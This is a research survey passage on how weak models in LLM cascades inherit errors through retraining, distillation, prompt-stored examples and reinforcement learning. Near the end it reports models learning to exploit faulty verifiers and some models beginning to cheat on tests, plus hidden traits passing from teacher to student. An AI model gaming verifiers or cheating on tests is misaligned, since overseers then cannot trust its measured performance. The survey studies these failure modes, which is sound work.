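Only experiments that retrain a weak model can show how its errors change from round to round, and their results conflict. Small text classifiers trained on a large model's labels came close to its accuracy and needed it less and less. Language models trained on a corrector's solutions to mathematics problems got worse until they failed on every problem. Other systems leave the weak model's parameters unchanged and add the stronger model's past work to the weak model's prompt.

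### Neural caching

Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) built an early cascade that keeps learning, an approach they called neural caching in *Cache & Distil*. An ordinary cache stores past answers and returns one when the same question comes back. In neural caching, a small model trains on the large model's past answers, so it can also respond to similar questions. The small model was T5-base and the large one was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, so the figures come from an early generation of language models.

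The four tasks were naming the emotion in a personal report, judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether a claim is true, and answering four-option science questions. The weak model started with 100 or 1,000 labels from the large model. The system then received roughly 5,300 to 8,500 queries and could send between 1,000 and 3,500 of them to the large model. After every 1,000 queries, Ramírez and colleagues reset the weak model to its original state and trained it on all the large model's labels so far. They used human labels only to measure accuracy.

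They compared several rules for choosing which queries to defer. Margin sampling is a confidence gate that defers a query if the weak model's two most likely answers have similar probabilities. Query by committee keeps the four previous versions of the weak model and defers if they disagree with the current one. Front-loading sends every query to the large model until the budget runs out, then leaves the rest to the weak model. This amounts to ordinary distillation. The table gives averages over the four tasks and the range of budgets.

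| Rule | Accuracy of delivered answers | Accuracy of the final weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Front-loading | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| Margin sampling | 75.7% | 70.1% |
| Query by committee | 75.5% | 70.6% |

The large model alone was right about 79% of the time. For the same number of calls, the two gates gave slightly more correct answers than front-loading, but the weak models they produced were no better. Their advantage came from sending the right queries to the large model, not from better training data. The figures also indicate that training on a set skewed towards doubtful queries did not measurably harm these classifiers.

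Training on the large model's mistakes reduced accuracy only slightly. The large model was wrong on about a fifth of all queries, and on the science questions it was wrong more often on those the gates selected. Ramírez and colleagues repeated the runs with every wrong label removed from the training data. The final weak model's accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points and the delivered accuracy by less than 1, with hardly any difference between the gates and front-loading. Removing a wrong label also leaves the weak model with one fewer training example, so replacing it with the right label might have helped more.

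Retraining every 100 queries instead of every 1,000 made almost no difference. But all these streams had a constant mix of queries, so a slightly outdated weak model was at little disadvantage.

### Online cascade learning

The system of Nie and colleagues also classifies text, but it never resets its two small models, a logistic regression and BERT-base. These models learn only from the labels of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the third level of the cascade, but Nie and colleagues measured accuracy against the datasets' human labels. This work is also early by 2026 standards.

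On film reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered all of the first 160 queries. By about the 4,000th, BERT-base handled most queries and only 30% reached GPT-3.5 Turbo. On hate speech in forum posts, the two small models together handled about 90% of the queries by the end. The cascade's accuracy there was 82.7%, compared with 83.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

The cascade saved more on some tasks than on others. The next table shows results for film reviews and for FEVER, a set of factual claims to mark as true or false. The share of queries shown is the largest the budget allowed.

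| Task | Share sent to GPT-3.5 Turbo | Cascade's accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 10% | 87.95% | 94.15% |
| Film reviews | 30% | 92.48% | 94.15% |
| Film reviews | 42% | 93.01% | 94.15% |
| Factual claims | 21% | 61.95% | 79.98% |
| Factual claims | 61% | 71.86% | 79.98% |
| Factual claims | 86% | 78.49% | 79.98% |

At the largest budgets, the cascade came within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-3.5 Turbo on both tasks. On the factual claims, though, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered up to 86% of the cascade's queries, so a large gap was unlikely.

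Assuming that GPT-3.5 Turbo was as accurate on the deferred queries as on all queries gives a rough estimate of the small models' own accuracy. At the middle budget, they got about 92% of the film reviews they answered themselves right, nearly as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo would have. On the factual claims they got about 59% right, when guessing would give 50%. If GPT-3.5 Turbo did somewhat worse on the deferred claims, say 75%, the estimate rises to 67%. Either way, the small models had learned to judge film reviews but not to check facts, which depends on knowledge that a few thousand labels can't supply.

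Nie and colleagues also compared the cascade with a BERT-base model distilled from the same number of GPT-3.5 Turbo labels. At the largest budget, the distilled model reached 90.2% on film reviews and 70.8% on factual claims, well below the cascade. But it answered every test query alone, while the cascade passed many to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The comparison favours a cascade over replacing the large model altogether. It doesn't show how much the continual updates contributed, because no baseline was a cascade whose small models stopped learning partway through the stream.

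### When the queries change

Nie and colleagues also tested two other orders of the film reviews. In the first, they sorted the reviews from shortest to longest, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is less accurate on long ones. Accuracy, averaged over the budgets, fell by 0.54 percentage points. In the second, they put all the comedy reviews in the last third of the stream, and accuracy rose by 0.08 points. With Llama 2 70B as the large model, accuracy fell by 0.33 points in the first test and rose by 0.49 points in the second.

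These shifts are mild. A reviewer who dislikes a comedy uses much the same words as one who dislikes a thriller, so the small models could apply what they had already learned.

Losses were much larger in a harsher test. In a University of Edinburgh master's thesis, *Efficient Large Language Model Invocation over Dynamic Data-Streams*, Vlahos (2024) ran neural caching on streams sorted by correct label, so that all the joyful reports, for instance, came before all the angry ones. The figures below are for margin sampling, averaged over three runs.

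| Task | Ordinary stream | Stream sorted by label |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 65.6% | 56.4% |
| Science questions | 68.0% | 39.2% |
| Factual claims | 71.6% | 59.7% |
| Film reviews | 88.8% | 87.0% |

Results fell most on the science questions because their labels are the letters A to D. A weak model that has trained on a long run of questions with the answer A learns mainly to answer A. Sorting by label creates an extreme shift that few real streams would have. The science results also call for some caution because, even without a shift, they were well below those of Ramírez and colleagues on the same task.

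The emotion task provides some evidence of a feedback loop. Vlahos suggests that after training on a run of examples with one label, the weak model may become more confident and pass fewer queries to the large model until the label changes. Random deferral avoids this because it ignores confidence. On an ordinary stream, it was the worst rule for this task, at 59.8% accuracy. On the sorted stream, it lost 7 points while margin sampling lost 9, and with retraining every 500 queries it was slightly more accurate than margin sampling, at 57.5% against 57.2%. These differences are small, and accuracy alone cannot show that rising confidence caused them.

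More frequent retraining helped on the sorted stream, though it had made little difference on ordinary streams. Halving the interval to 500 queries raised random deferral by 4.6 points and a gate based on the spread of the weak model's probabilities by 2 points. Vlahos then tried discarding older labels and training only on the 500 most recent ones from the large model. Random deferral gained another 1.6 points, but margin sampling lost 0.4. Old labels bias the weak model towards answers that are no longer common, but discarding them leaves it with much less to learn from.

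### Teaching through the prompt

Inter-Cascade (Wu et al.) teaches the weak model by adding strategies from the strong model to the weak model's prompt. The system stores each strategy with the original query and the strong model's answer. It finds the entries most relevant to a new query by comparing numerical summaries of the queries' text.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one. They report that, across eight benchmarks, the weak model's accuracy rose by up to 33 percentage points and the whole system's by up to 6.4, compared with a cascade that stores nothing. Calls to the strong model fell by up to 48%. The weak model had a lot of room to improve, since it got only 13% right by itself on one set of varied school mathematics problems.

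In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a few hundred tasks and stored everything it did, including its reasoning. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then took over. At each step, it received similar steps from the stored runs and proposed an action three times. If the three proposals agreed, the system carried out the action. Otherwise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the action for that step.

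On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, this gave the following success rates:

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with stored examples | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with stored examples and deferral | 96% |

The full system cost 2.4 cents per task, compared with 5.9 cents for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sarukkai and colleagues think it outperformed its teacher because the stored runs also contain information about how the simulated world behaves. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate email, calendars and other applications, the full system achieved only 79% of the teacher's accuracy, at less than a third of the cost. In both benchmarks, a program rather than a model checks whether the agent completed the task.

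The store in these experiments stayed fixed after the initial runs, so the weak model's behaviour never influenced what it was shown later. The experiments therefore did not test the effects of a feedback loop. Inter-Cascade has such a loop, because the weak model's confidence determines which queries reach the strong model, and so which strategies enter the store.

### How a wrong entry spreads

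Suppose the support desk uses Inter-Cascade, and the strong model confidently answers that customers have 30 days to return sale goods when the shop allows 14. The error can then spread like this:

1. The system stores the question, the wrong answer and a strategy based on it.
2. Another customer asks about returning a discounted coat. The stored question is similar, so its entry goes into the weak model's prompt.
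3. The weak model, which used to be unsure about sale goods, now has an example to copy. It answers "30 days" with high confidence.
4. The confidence passes the threshold, so the system does not defer the query. The strong model gets no second chance to answer correctly, and the store gains no competing entry.

Inter-Cascade has some protection against step 1. Wu and colleagues set the strong model's confidence threshold with the calibration procedure for fixed cascades, which limits the error rate among the answers it keeps. This matters because Gemini 2.0 Flash got 20% to 31% of the questions wrong in the four main benchmarks. But the procedure doesn't limit how often the system uses a wrong entry. If the shop's store holds 200 entries and 10 are wrong, the error rate is 5%. If one of those 10 is about sale goods, and a tenth of customers ask about sale goods, that entry may affect a tenth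 of the traffic.

The agreement test of Sarukkai and colleagues has a different weakness, because all three proposals come from the same prompt and a misleading example in it affects all of them. If the weak model would choose a certain wrong action 30% of the time without examples, three independent proposals would all contain that action 2.7% of the time, so deferral would catch most of these errors. If a misleading example raises the chance to 90%, all three contain it 73% of the time, and the system treats their agreement as a sign that the action is right.

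The store probably contains some faulty examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 11% of the ALFWorld test tasks. If it failed as often while filling the store, and no one removed the failures, about 55 of the 500 stored runs are failures.

Neither paper's main comparisons separate the effect of correct entries from the effect of wrong ones. Wu and colleagues compare their system with one version that stores questions and answers without strategies and another that retrieves strategies at random. Sarukkai and colleagues vary whether the weak model has examples and whether it can defer. To measure the harm from wrong entries, an experimenter would have to plant a known error in the store, run the same queries with and without it, and count how many answers changed.

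Stored errors are easier to correct than errors in a model's parameters because people can find and delete them. If the shop discovers the mistake about sale goods, it can search for stored entries on returns. If it had retrained the weak model instead, it would have to remove the wrong examples from the training data and train again.

### Retraining on worked solutions

Rajput and colleagues ran the retraining experiments that most closely match the support desk's verify-all cascade. They applied corrective retraining to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K problems, with gpt-4o-mini as the verifier, and measured error on 300 separate problems.

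Without retraining, the cascade's delivered error stayed near 13%. With retraining, it ranged from 14% to 32%, while the apparent error stayed near 3%. Random variation in the choice of test problems can't explain the 32% result, because with 300 problems its 95% interval is about 27% to 37%, well above 13%.

Further training raised the weak model's own error rate to 100%. Rajput and colleagues tried OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o as correctors, then Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the weak model's family. They also tried a weak model with 1.5 billion parameters. The weak model got worse with every corrector, and no run improved it. They attribute the decline to training on the hardest problems with solutions in an unfamiliar style, which eventually broke the weak model's output format.

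That explanation raises the possibility that part of the gap between 3% and 32% comes from faulty marking rather than errors the verifier missed. A marking program must find the final answer in the text before comparing it with the reference, so it may mark a solution wrong if a retrained model presents the right number in an unexpected way. The verifier, which reads the whole solution, would be right to accept it. Checking a few dozen of the accepted "errors" by hand would show how much of the gap comes from faulty marking.

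Rajput and colleagues also say that a cascade's own monitoring cannot detect the collapse. This is plausible for apparent error, which mostly covers answers that the verifier has already accepted, but implausible for the deferral rate. If the weak model gets everything wrong, delivered error can stay at or below 32% only if the verifier rejects at least 68% of its answers, and the operator would notice the higher bill. A moderate decline in the weak model's accuracy is more dangerous, because the extra cost may be too small to attract attention.

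### Eight rounds of agent training

More recent work shows that repeated training on free-form output does not always end in collapse. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained agents for eight rounds, collecting new data from the latest version after each round. The teacher was a frozen copy of the weak model that was given written guidance on how to do the task. The weak model learned to behave as if it had the guidance too. The setup had no deferral, so it was not a cascade, but its training data raise the same question of whether a weak model should learn from situations that its own mistakes created.

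The experiments varied which model had taken the earlier steps of a task and which model wrote the current action. In every version, the training target was the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of text. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rates on ToolQA, which requires answering questions with tools, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Training data | ToolQA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
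| No training | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Teacher's earlier steps, teacher's action | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| Weak model's earlier steps, teacher's action | 81.1% | 73.3% |
| Weak model's earlier steps, weak model's action | 74.5% | 58.9% |

The version in which the teacher continues from the weak model's earlier steps most resembles corrective retraining. It had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Between 83% and 85% of its training examples contained an uncorrected earlier mistake, compared with 14% to 19% when the teacher had taken all the steps. Having many of the weak model's uncorrected mistakes in the training set is therefore not harmful in itself.

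Gao and colleagues also report a trend that differs from the rising miss rate predicted by the two-population model. Over the rounds, the weak model left fewer mistakes uncorrected, and the teacher recognised a larger share of those that remained. However, their teacher's guidance described common mistakes, an advantage that a cascade's verifier normally lacks. A cascade's verifier also judges finished answers instead of continuing a task.

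### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single difference can explain the outcomes. The table sets out the main ones.

| Study | What the weak model produces | What it trains on | Starting point each time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramírez and colleagues | A label | An initial set of labels, then deferred queries | Original model | Small gain over distillation |
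| Nie and colleagues | A label | Nearly all early queries, then deferred and random ones | Current version | Close to the large model at high budgets |
| Rajput and colleagues | A worked solution | Rejected problems only | Original model | Decline, then collapse |
| Gao and colleagues | Reasoning and actions | Every training task equally | Current version | Large gains |

How far training can lower a model's score depends on the type of output. A classifier chooses from a fixed list, so it can't lose its format, and on a balanced task with two labels even a useless one is right about half the time. A model that writes out solutions can start to reason badly, lose the expected layout or stop stating a final answer, and any of these can reduce its score to zero. But the agents of Gao and colleagues also produced free text and improved on every benchmark, so free-form output doesn't always lead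 to collapse.

The choice of training examples is a stronger candidate. In the classification systems, early labels covered the whole range of queries and stayed in the training data as later labels became more selective. In the agent experiments, every task contributed the same number of examples, whether or not the weak model had failed at it. Only Rajput and colleagues trained exclusively on rejected answers. Their simulated classifier improved, but it too kept an initial set of 140 labelled examples. Gao and colleagues found that giving more weight to the teacher's complete runs early on, and to the weak model's own actions later, worked better than a constant mixture.

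Style may also have played a part. The agents learned from a copy of themselves, so the training text was close to what they would have written anyway, whereas the mathematics models had to imitate another model's way of setting out a solution. The weak model collapsed with the larger Qwen model as corrector, as it did with the OpenAI models, which suggests that differences between model families weren't the whole problem. Styles may differ enough within a family to cause trouble too.

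The weak models also differed in how much they could improve. The logistic regression started untrained, and the agents completed only 17% of the ToolQA tasks before training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was already competent at school mathematics, so further training was less likely to help and more likely to do damage. This difference can't fully explain the results either, because the weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model also declined.

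Finally, the training recipe may have caused the collapse. Rajput and colleagues used one random seed, so another run might go differently. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline itself, since it occurred with several correctors and two weak models. But all these runs used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, so a poorly chosen rate could have harmed all of them. Ramírez and colleagues also set aside some of the labels and stopped training when results on them no longer improved. Rajput and colleagues do not report doing this, and it might have ended a run before the format broke.

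A controlled comparison would keep the weak model, corrector, problems and number of training examples the same, and change only the training set. Four sets would separate most of the explanations:

- The corrector's solutions to rejected problems, as in the original runs.
- The corrector's solutions to a random selection of problems.
- An equal mixture of the two.
- The weak model's own correct solutions to a random selection of problems.

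If only the first set causes collapse, the cause is the selection of examples. If the first three do and the fourth does not, the likely cause is the corrector's style. If all four do, the cause is the training recipe, because training a model on what it already does correctly should not make it collapse. Each run would need several seeds and learning rates, a copy of the model that is not retrained for comparison, and grading that recognises a correct answer in any format.

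The same experiment could test whether adding randomly chosen queries to the training set fixes corrective retraining. At the support desk, the corrector already writes 250 answers a day. If it also answered 250 randomly chosen queries, the training set would regain the easy questions and, on average, include corrected answers to about 30 of the 120 queries for which the verifier accepts a wrong answer each day. This would double the corrector's bill on days when the shop collects training data. The experiments on classifiers and agents suggest that the broader set would be safer, but none of these studies tested it on a language model in a verify-all cascade.

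## Experiments on whether the weak model inherits errors

Retraining experiments usually measure how many errors the weak model makes, but not where they came from. For example, Ramírez and colleagues got a small gain by removing the large model's wrong labels. Those labels may have taught the weak model those particular mistakes, or they may have made it slightly worse at everything. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have planted a known error in a teacher model and looked for it in the student.

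At the support desk, the weak model could end up giving customers 30 days to return sale goods, instead of 14, in three ways:

- It copies a label. The corrector writes "30 days", and the answer enters the training set.
- It never sees a correction. The weak model already answers "30 days", the verifier accepts this, and the query stays out of the corrective training set.
- It acquires a trait that the training text does not visibly contain. The corrector's answers never mention sale goods, but training on them still moves the weak model towards the corrector's habits.

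A missing correction preserves an error that the weak model already had, so only copying and hidden traits count as inheritance.

### A planted error

*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of copying. The models had to score eight items, such as products for a shopping query, and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their answers. Before distillation, the students had left it out at most once in 808 answers. The tests covered six teacher-student pairs from four model families, with students of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters.

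The students learned through on-policy distillation. The student writes the answers, and at each token (a word or part of a word) the training compares its probabilities with the teacher's. The measure of the difference is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has two versions:

forward KL = Σ *T*(*v*) log(*T*(*v*)/*S*(*v*))

reverse KL = Σ *S*(*v*) log(*S*(*v*)/*T*(*v*))

*T*(*v*) and *S*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, including the planted error, but forward KL weights each token by *T*(*v*) and reverse KL weights it by *S*(*v*).

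Forward-KL training samples the next token from the teacher and makes that token more likely in the student. Reverse-KL training samples the token from the student and scores it using the teacher's probability. If the student ends the list early only 7 times in 10,000, reverse-KL training almost never scores an early ending, so it does little to make early endings more likely.

For a choice between the error and the correct token, Li and colleagues derive how strongly each version pushes the student towards the error. Let *s* be the student's probability of making the error and *t* the teacher's, with logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). The push on logit(*s*), per unit of learning rate, is:

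forward push = 2(*t* − *s*)

reverse push = 2*s*(1 − *s*)(logit(*t*) − logit(*s*))

With a teacher that makes the error 20% of the time, this gives:

| Student's error rate | Forward push | Reverse push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.399 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.380 | 0.064 |
| 3% | 0.340 | 0.122 |
| 10% | 0.200 | 0.146 |

The forward push is almost 50 times as strong as the reverse push at the lowest rate, but the two are similar at 10%. Li and colleagues found that the formula correctly predicts which version passes on the error. It does not correctly predict how quickly this happens, partly because training on other tokens changes the same parameters.

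### Results after 42 steps

After 42 training steps of 128 queries each, forward KL raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL by less than 0.05. The last column shows sequence-level distillation, which fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Sequence-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
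| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

The item scores of the students trained with reverse KL moved closer to their teachers' scores, but the decision to end the list hardly changed.

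An intervention gives good evidence for the explanation. Li and colleagues increased the size of reverse KL's update at the seventh item, where the error occurs, to match forward KL's. They kept the direction of that update the same and changed nothing elsewhere. The Qwen3 students then made the error in about 20% of their answers and the Llama students in about 24%, compared with 0.05% and zero without the change. Just tripling the size of the update at that item produced the error in 7% of the Qwen3 students' answers.

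The same contrast appeared when the planted error was a repeated item and when it was a wrong number in a database query. The wrong number is closest to a wrong return period, because the output looks normal but gives a different result. The test of the wrong number covered only one such error in one model family. On training questions chosen to include that number, students trained with forward KL made the error at about the teacher's rate of 12.9%, while those trained with reverse KL never made it in 1,700 answers.

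Students learned a longer error only in part. When the teacher sometimes replaced an item's code with an invented ten-token code, students trained with forward KL learned to depart from the real codes in 12% of answers, but none wrote the teacher's invented code.

### When reverse KL passes on the error

Reverse KL can delay an error without preventing it. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 runs came to make the error about as often as the teacher. The other five still almost never made it. With the same task and training recipe, two of eight Olmo 3 runs and one of 24 Llama runs acquired the error.

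A student that already makes the error occasionally can start making it often much sooner. In Qwen3 students that started with an error rate of 0.11%, the rate rose by 11.7 percentage points within 42 steps, while in those that started at 0.05% it rose by about 1 point. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 student, the threshold for this faster rise was a starting rate between 0.09% and 0.33%. An operator would struggle to tell whether a weak model is above such a threshold, because at an error rate of 0.11% it takes about 2,700 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

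When a student learns a frequent decision from its teacher, it can also pick up a rare one. Li and colleagues built a student that often ran past the end of the list and never stopped early. Training it with reverse KL on a teacher with a planted early-stopping error fixed the overruns, but the student then stopped early in 9% of its answers. Training with a teacher that lacked the planted error fixed the overruns just as well, and the student stopped early in less than 0.1% of its answers. Correcting the overruns was therefore not enough to cause the new error.

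A teacher's natural habits may spread to the student more easily than planted errors. In a much longer run on mathematics problems, Li and colleagues tracked 1,248 phrases that the teacher used but that never appeared in a sample of 1,024 initial answers from the student. For the median phrase, training closed 97% of the gap between the student's frequency of use and the teacher's, even though this run also used reverse KL.

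Models are usually tested with greedy decoding, which can miss an inherited error because it always picks the most probable token. A mistake with a probability of 20% never appears if the correct token has 80%. The Qwen3 students passed greedy tests almost perfectly while making the error in up to a fifth of their sampled answers. Greedy decoding did reveal some of the damage in Llama and Olmo 3. Li and colleagues recommend testing sampled answers as well, which matters most for a cascade that sends sampled answers to customers.

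### From distillation to a cascade's training set

A retrained cascade usually fine-tunes the weak model on the corrector's finished answers, so the sequence-level results are the closest match. Sequence-level training doesn't protect the weak model from copying errors, because it increases the probability of whatever the corrector wrote, however unlikely the weak model was to write it. Across all the pairs and both list errors, the students' error rates rose by 18.5 to 23.2 percentage points, increases roughly equal to the teachers' error rates.

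Most of those runs took 71 steps and started from a student that had not yet been fine-tuned for the task. But fine-tuning also passed on the error when it used the same initial Qwen3 student, the same queries and the same 42 steps as reverse KL, which had not passed it on. Fine-tuning raised the error rate by 10.1 percentage points under these conditions.

The corrector's decoding method affects which errors the weak model can copy. The teachers with the planted error returned complete lists under greedy decoding, so greedy decoding may keep a corrector's occasional mistakes out of the training set. It would not help with the return period if "30 days" is the corrector's most likely answer, because every label on that question would then contain the mistake.

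### Correctors that follow the weak model's draft

The corrector can also inherit an error from the weak model. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested how well a teacher could complete a student's mathematics solution after the student had gone wrong. The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the teacher was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. The experimenters cut each of 150 wrong and 150 correct solutions at eight points, from the beginning to seven eighths of the way through, and had the teacher write 16 continuations from each cut.

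For 85 of the student's wrong solutions, the teacher could solve the problem at least half the time without a draft. On these problems, its accuracy fell from 0.82 without a draft to 0.29 when it continued from most of the student's draft. The share of continuations that ended in the student's wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%. Draft length alone doesn't explain the drop, because the teacher's accuracy stayed at or above 0.93 when it continued correct drafts.

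The same teacher could still recognise errors when asked to look for them. A larger model that had the reference answer judged between 73% and 81% of the errors the teacher pointed out to be real, and this share barely varied with how badly the teacher did at continuing the draft. These figures don't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

A corrector that sees the weak model's answer might therefore return the weak model's mistake as a label. If the support desk's corrector repeated a tenth of the 180 wrong answers that the verifier sends it each day, it could add 18 wrong labels to the usual 12.5. Wrong labels would then make up about 12% of the corrective training set instead of 5%, and delivered error would rise from 13.25% to about 15%. The weak model would also train on its own mistakes as if a stronger model had confirmed them.

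The risk may be smaller in a cascade, where the corrector reads a rejected answer and writes a new one, than in this experiment, where the model continued someone else's reasoning mid-sentence. It is safest for the corrector to answer from the query alone. If it needs the draft, it could list the errors before writing a fresh answer.

The experimenters used a related method for training, in which the teacher criticised a wrong solution, the student rewrote it from the last error, and the teacher graded the rewrite with access to the criticism. The student averaged 54.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1 under ordinary on-policy distillation. But the teacher was also given the reference answer when it wrote the criticism, and a working cascade doesn't have that answer.

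### Traits that the training text does not show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from text that has no apparent connection with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it with openly available models:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
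2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction about the animal.
5. The experimenters ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some settings, the student names the teacher's animal far more often after training than before. The training text never mentions the animal, so inspecting or filtering the text for mentions of it can't prevent this.

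*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. A cascade that pairs models from different developers is therefore less exposed. The agent experiments of Gao and colleagues met this condition because their teacher was a copy of the weak model with extra guidance. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which a trait passed between different models when the training queries covered a broad range of subjects, and a support desk's queries are much more varied than lists of numbers.

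Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small trained correction, whose rank limits how complex it can be. In one test with a Qwen model, the probability of naming a wolf was 8.9% before training. After training, it was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

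The effect also depended on the system instruction. The probability reached 50.4% when training and testing used the same general instruction, but it never exceeded 13.1% at any rank when the test had no system instruction. An operator who retrains with LoRA and keeps the same instruction would meet both conditions under which the effect was strongest.

These experiments concern preferences rather than wrong answers, so they don't establish that a corrector's mistaken belief about returns could reach the weak model through answers about parcels. However, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire both the teacher's trait and related ones, so testing for one suspected trait may miss others.

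Reverse KL may not prevent this kind of transmission either. Li and colleagues cite a study by Askin and colleagues (2026) in which on-policy distillation with reverse KL transmitted a hidden trait more strongly than ordinary fine-tuning did. They suggest that such traits spread through choices the student makes often, much as correcting the overruns also passed on the early endings.

Some of what a student model learns from its teacher can survive later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined twelve models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Their method used only sentence structure and identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve, although most had since been trained further without its answers. This result concerns style, so an inherited factual error might be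 easier to remove.

### Reinforcement learning with a faulty verifier

In reinforcement learning, the weak model writes several answers to a query, and training makes the ones that the verifier accepts more likely. Because the model is given no answer to copy, a new error must first appear in its own output, as under reverse KL.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of this kind of training and found that they broadly support Egashira and colleagues' view that the pattern of a verifier's errors matters more than their number. Random errors are equally likely on any answer, but systematic errors depend on something in the query or the answer, so the model may learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

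For random errors, theory predicts that learning speed is proportional to one minus the miss rate minus the false-rejection rate. At the support desk this is 1 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, so learning would take about twice as long as without errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model's accuracy on competition mathematics still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

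An operator who knows the rates of random error can adjust for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, tested a verifier that accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of correct ones. One of their two corrections replaces each reward *R*, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, with

(*R* − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.2)

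An accepted answer now receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one receives −0.14. A correct answer therefore receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same averages a perfect verifier would give. Both corrections brought results close to those with error-free rewards.

The effect of systematic errors depends on what the model already tends to do. In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. They then extended the experiments to a range of short phrases, recording how common each phrase was before training and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average.

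| | Answers with the phrase are better than average | Answers with the phrase are worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Common before training | Accuracy levels off | Accuracy collapses |
| Rare before training | The phrase can spread and accuracy level off | The phrase fades, with little effect |

A bad habit that the model rarely shows is therefore unlikely to spread, which agrees with the results for reverse KL. Fine-tuning can remove this protection by first making the habit more common. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models trained on a teacher's worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating on the tests. Within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models trained without the worked examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. These counts are too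 small to show that the examples made cheating more likely.

Occasional correct verdicts can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier on every tenth step, accuracy no longer levelled off early, and it later approached its normal value. To prevent a collapse, they had to use the perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases, the model kept producing the words that the faulty verifier rewarded, but combined them with correct reasoning.

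Wrong acceptances sometimes do little harm. Gupta and Joshi describe programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. These false passes raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. This is the clearest example of errors that do not spread but persist because nobody corrects them.

Self-training is riskier because the accepted mistakes become the standard for new answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 percentage points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. One correction for random errors failed in this setting even with the true error rates. At the support desk, most of the wrong labels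 in self-training are also the weak model's own mistakes, but the loss of accuracy could differ because these experiments used reinforcement learning.

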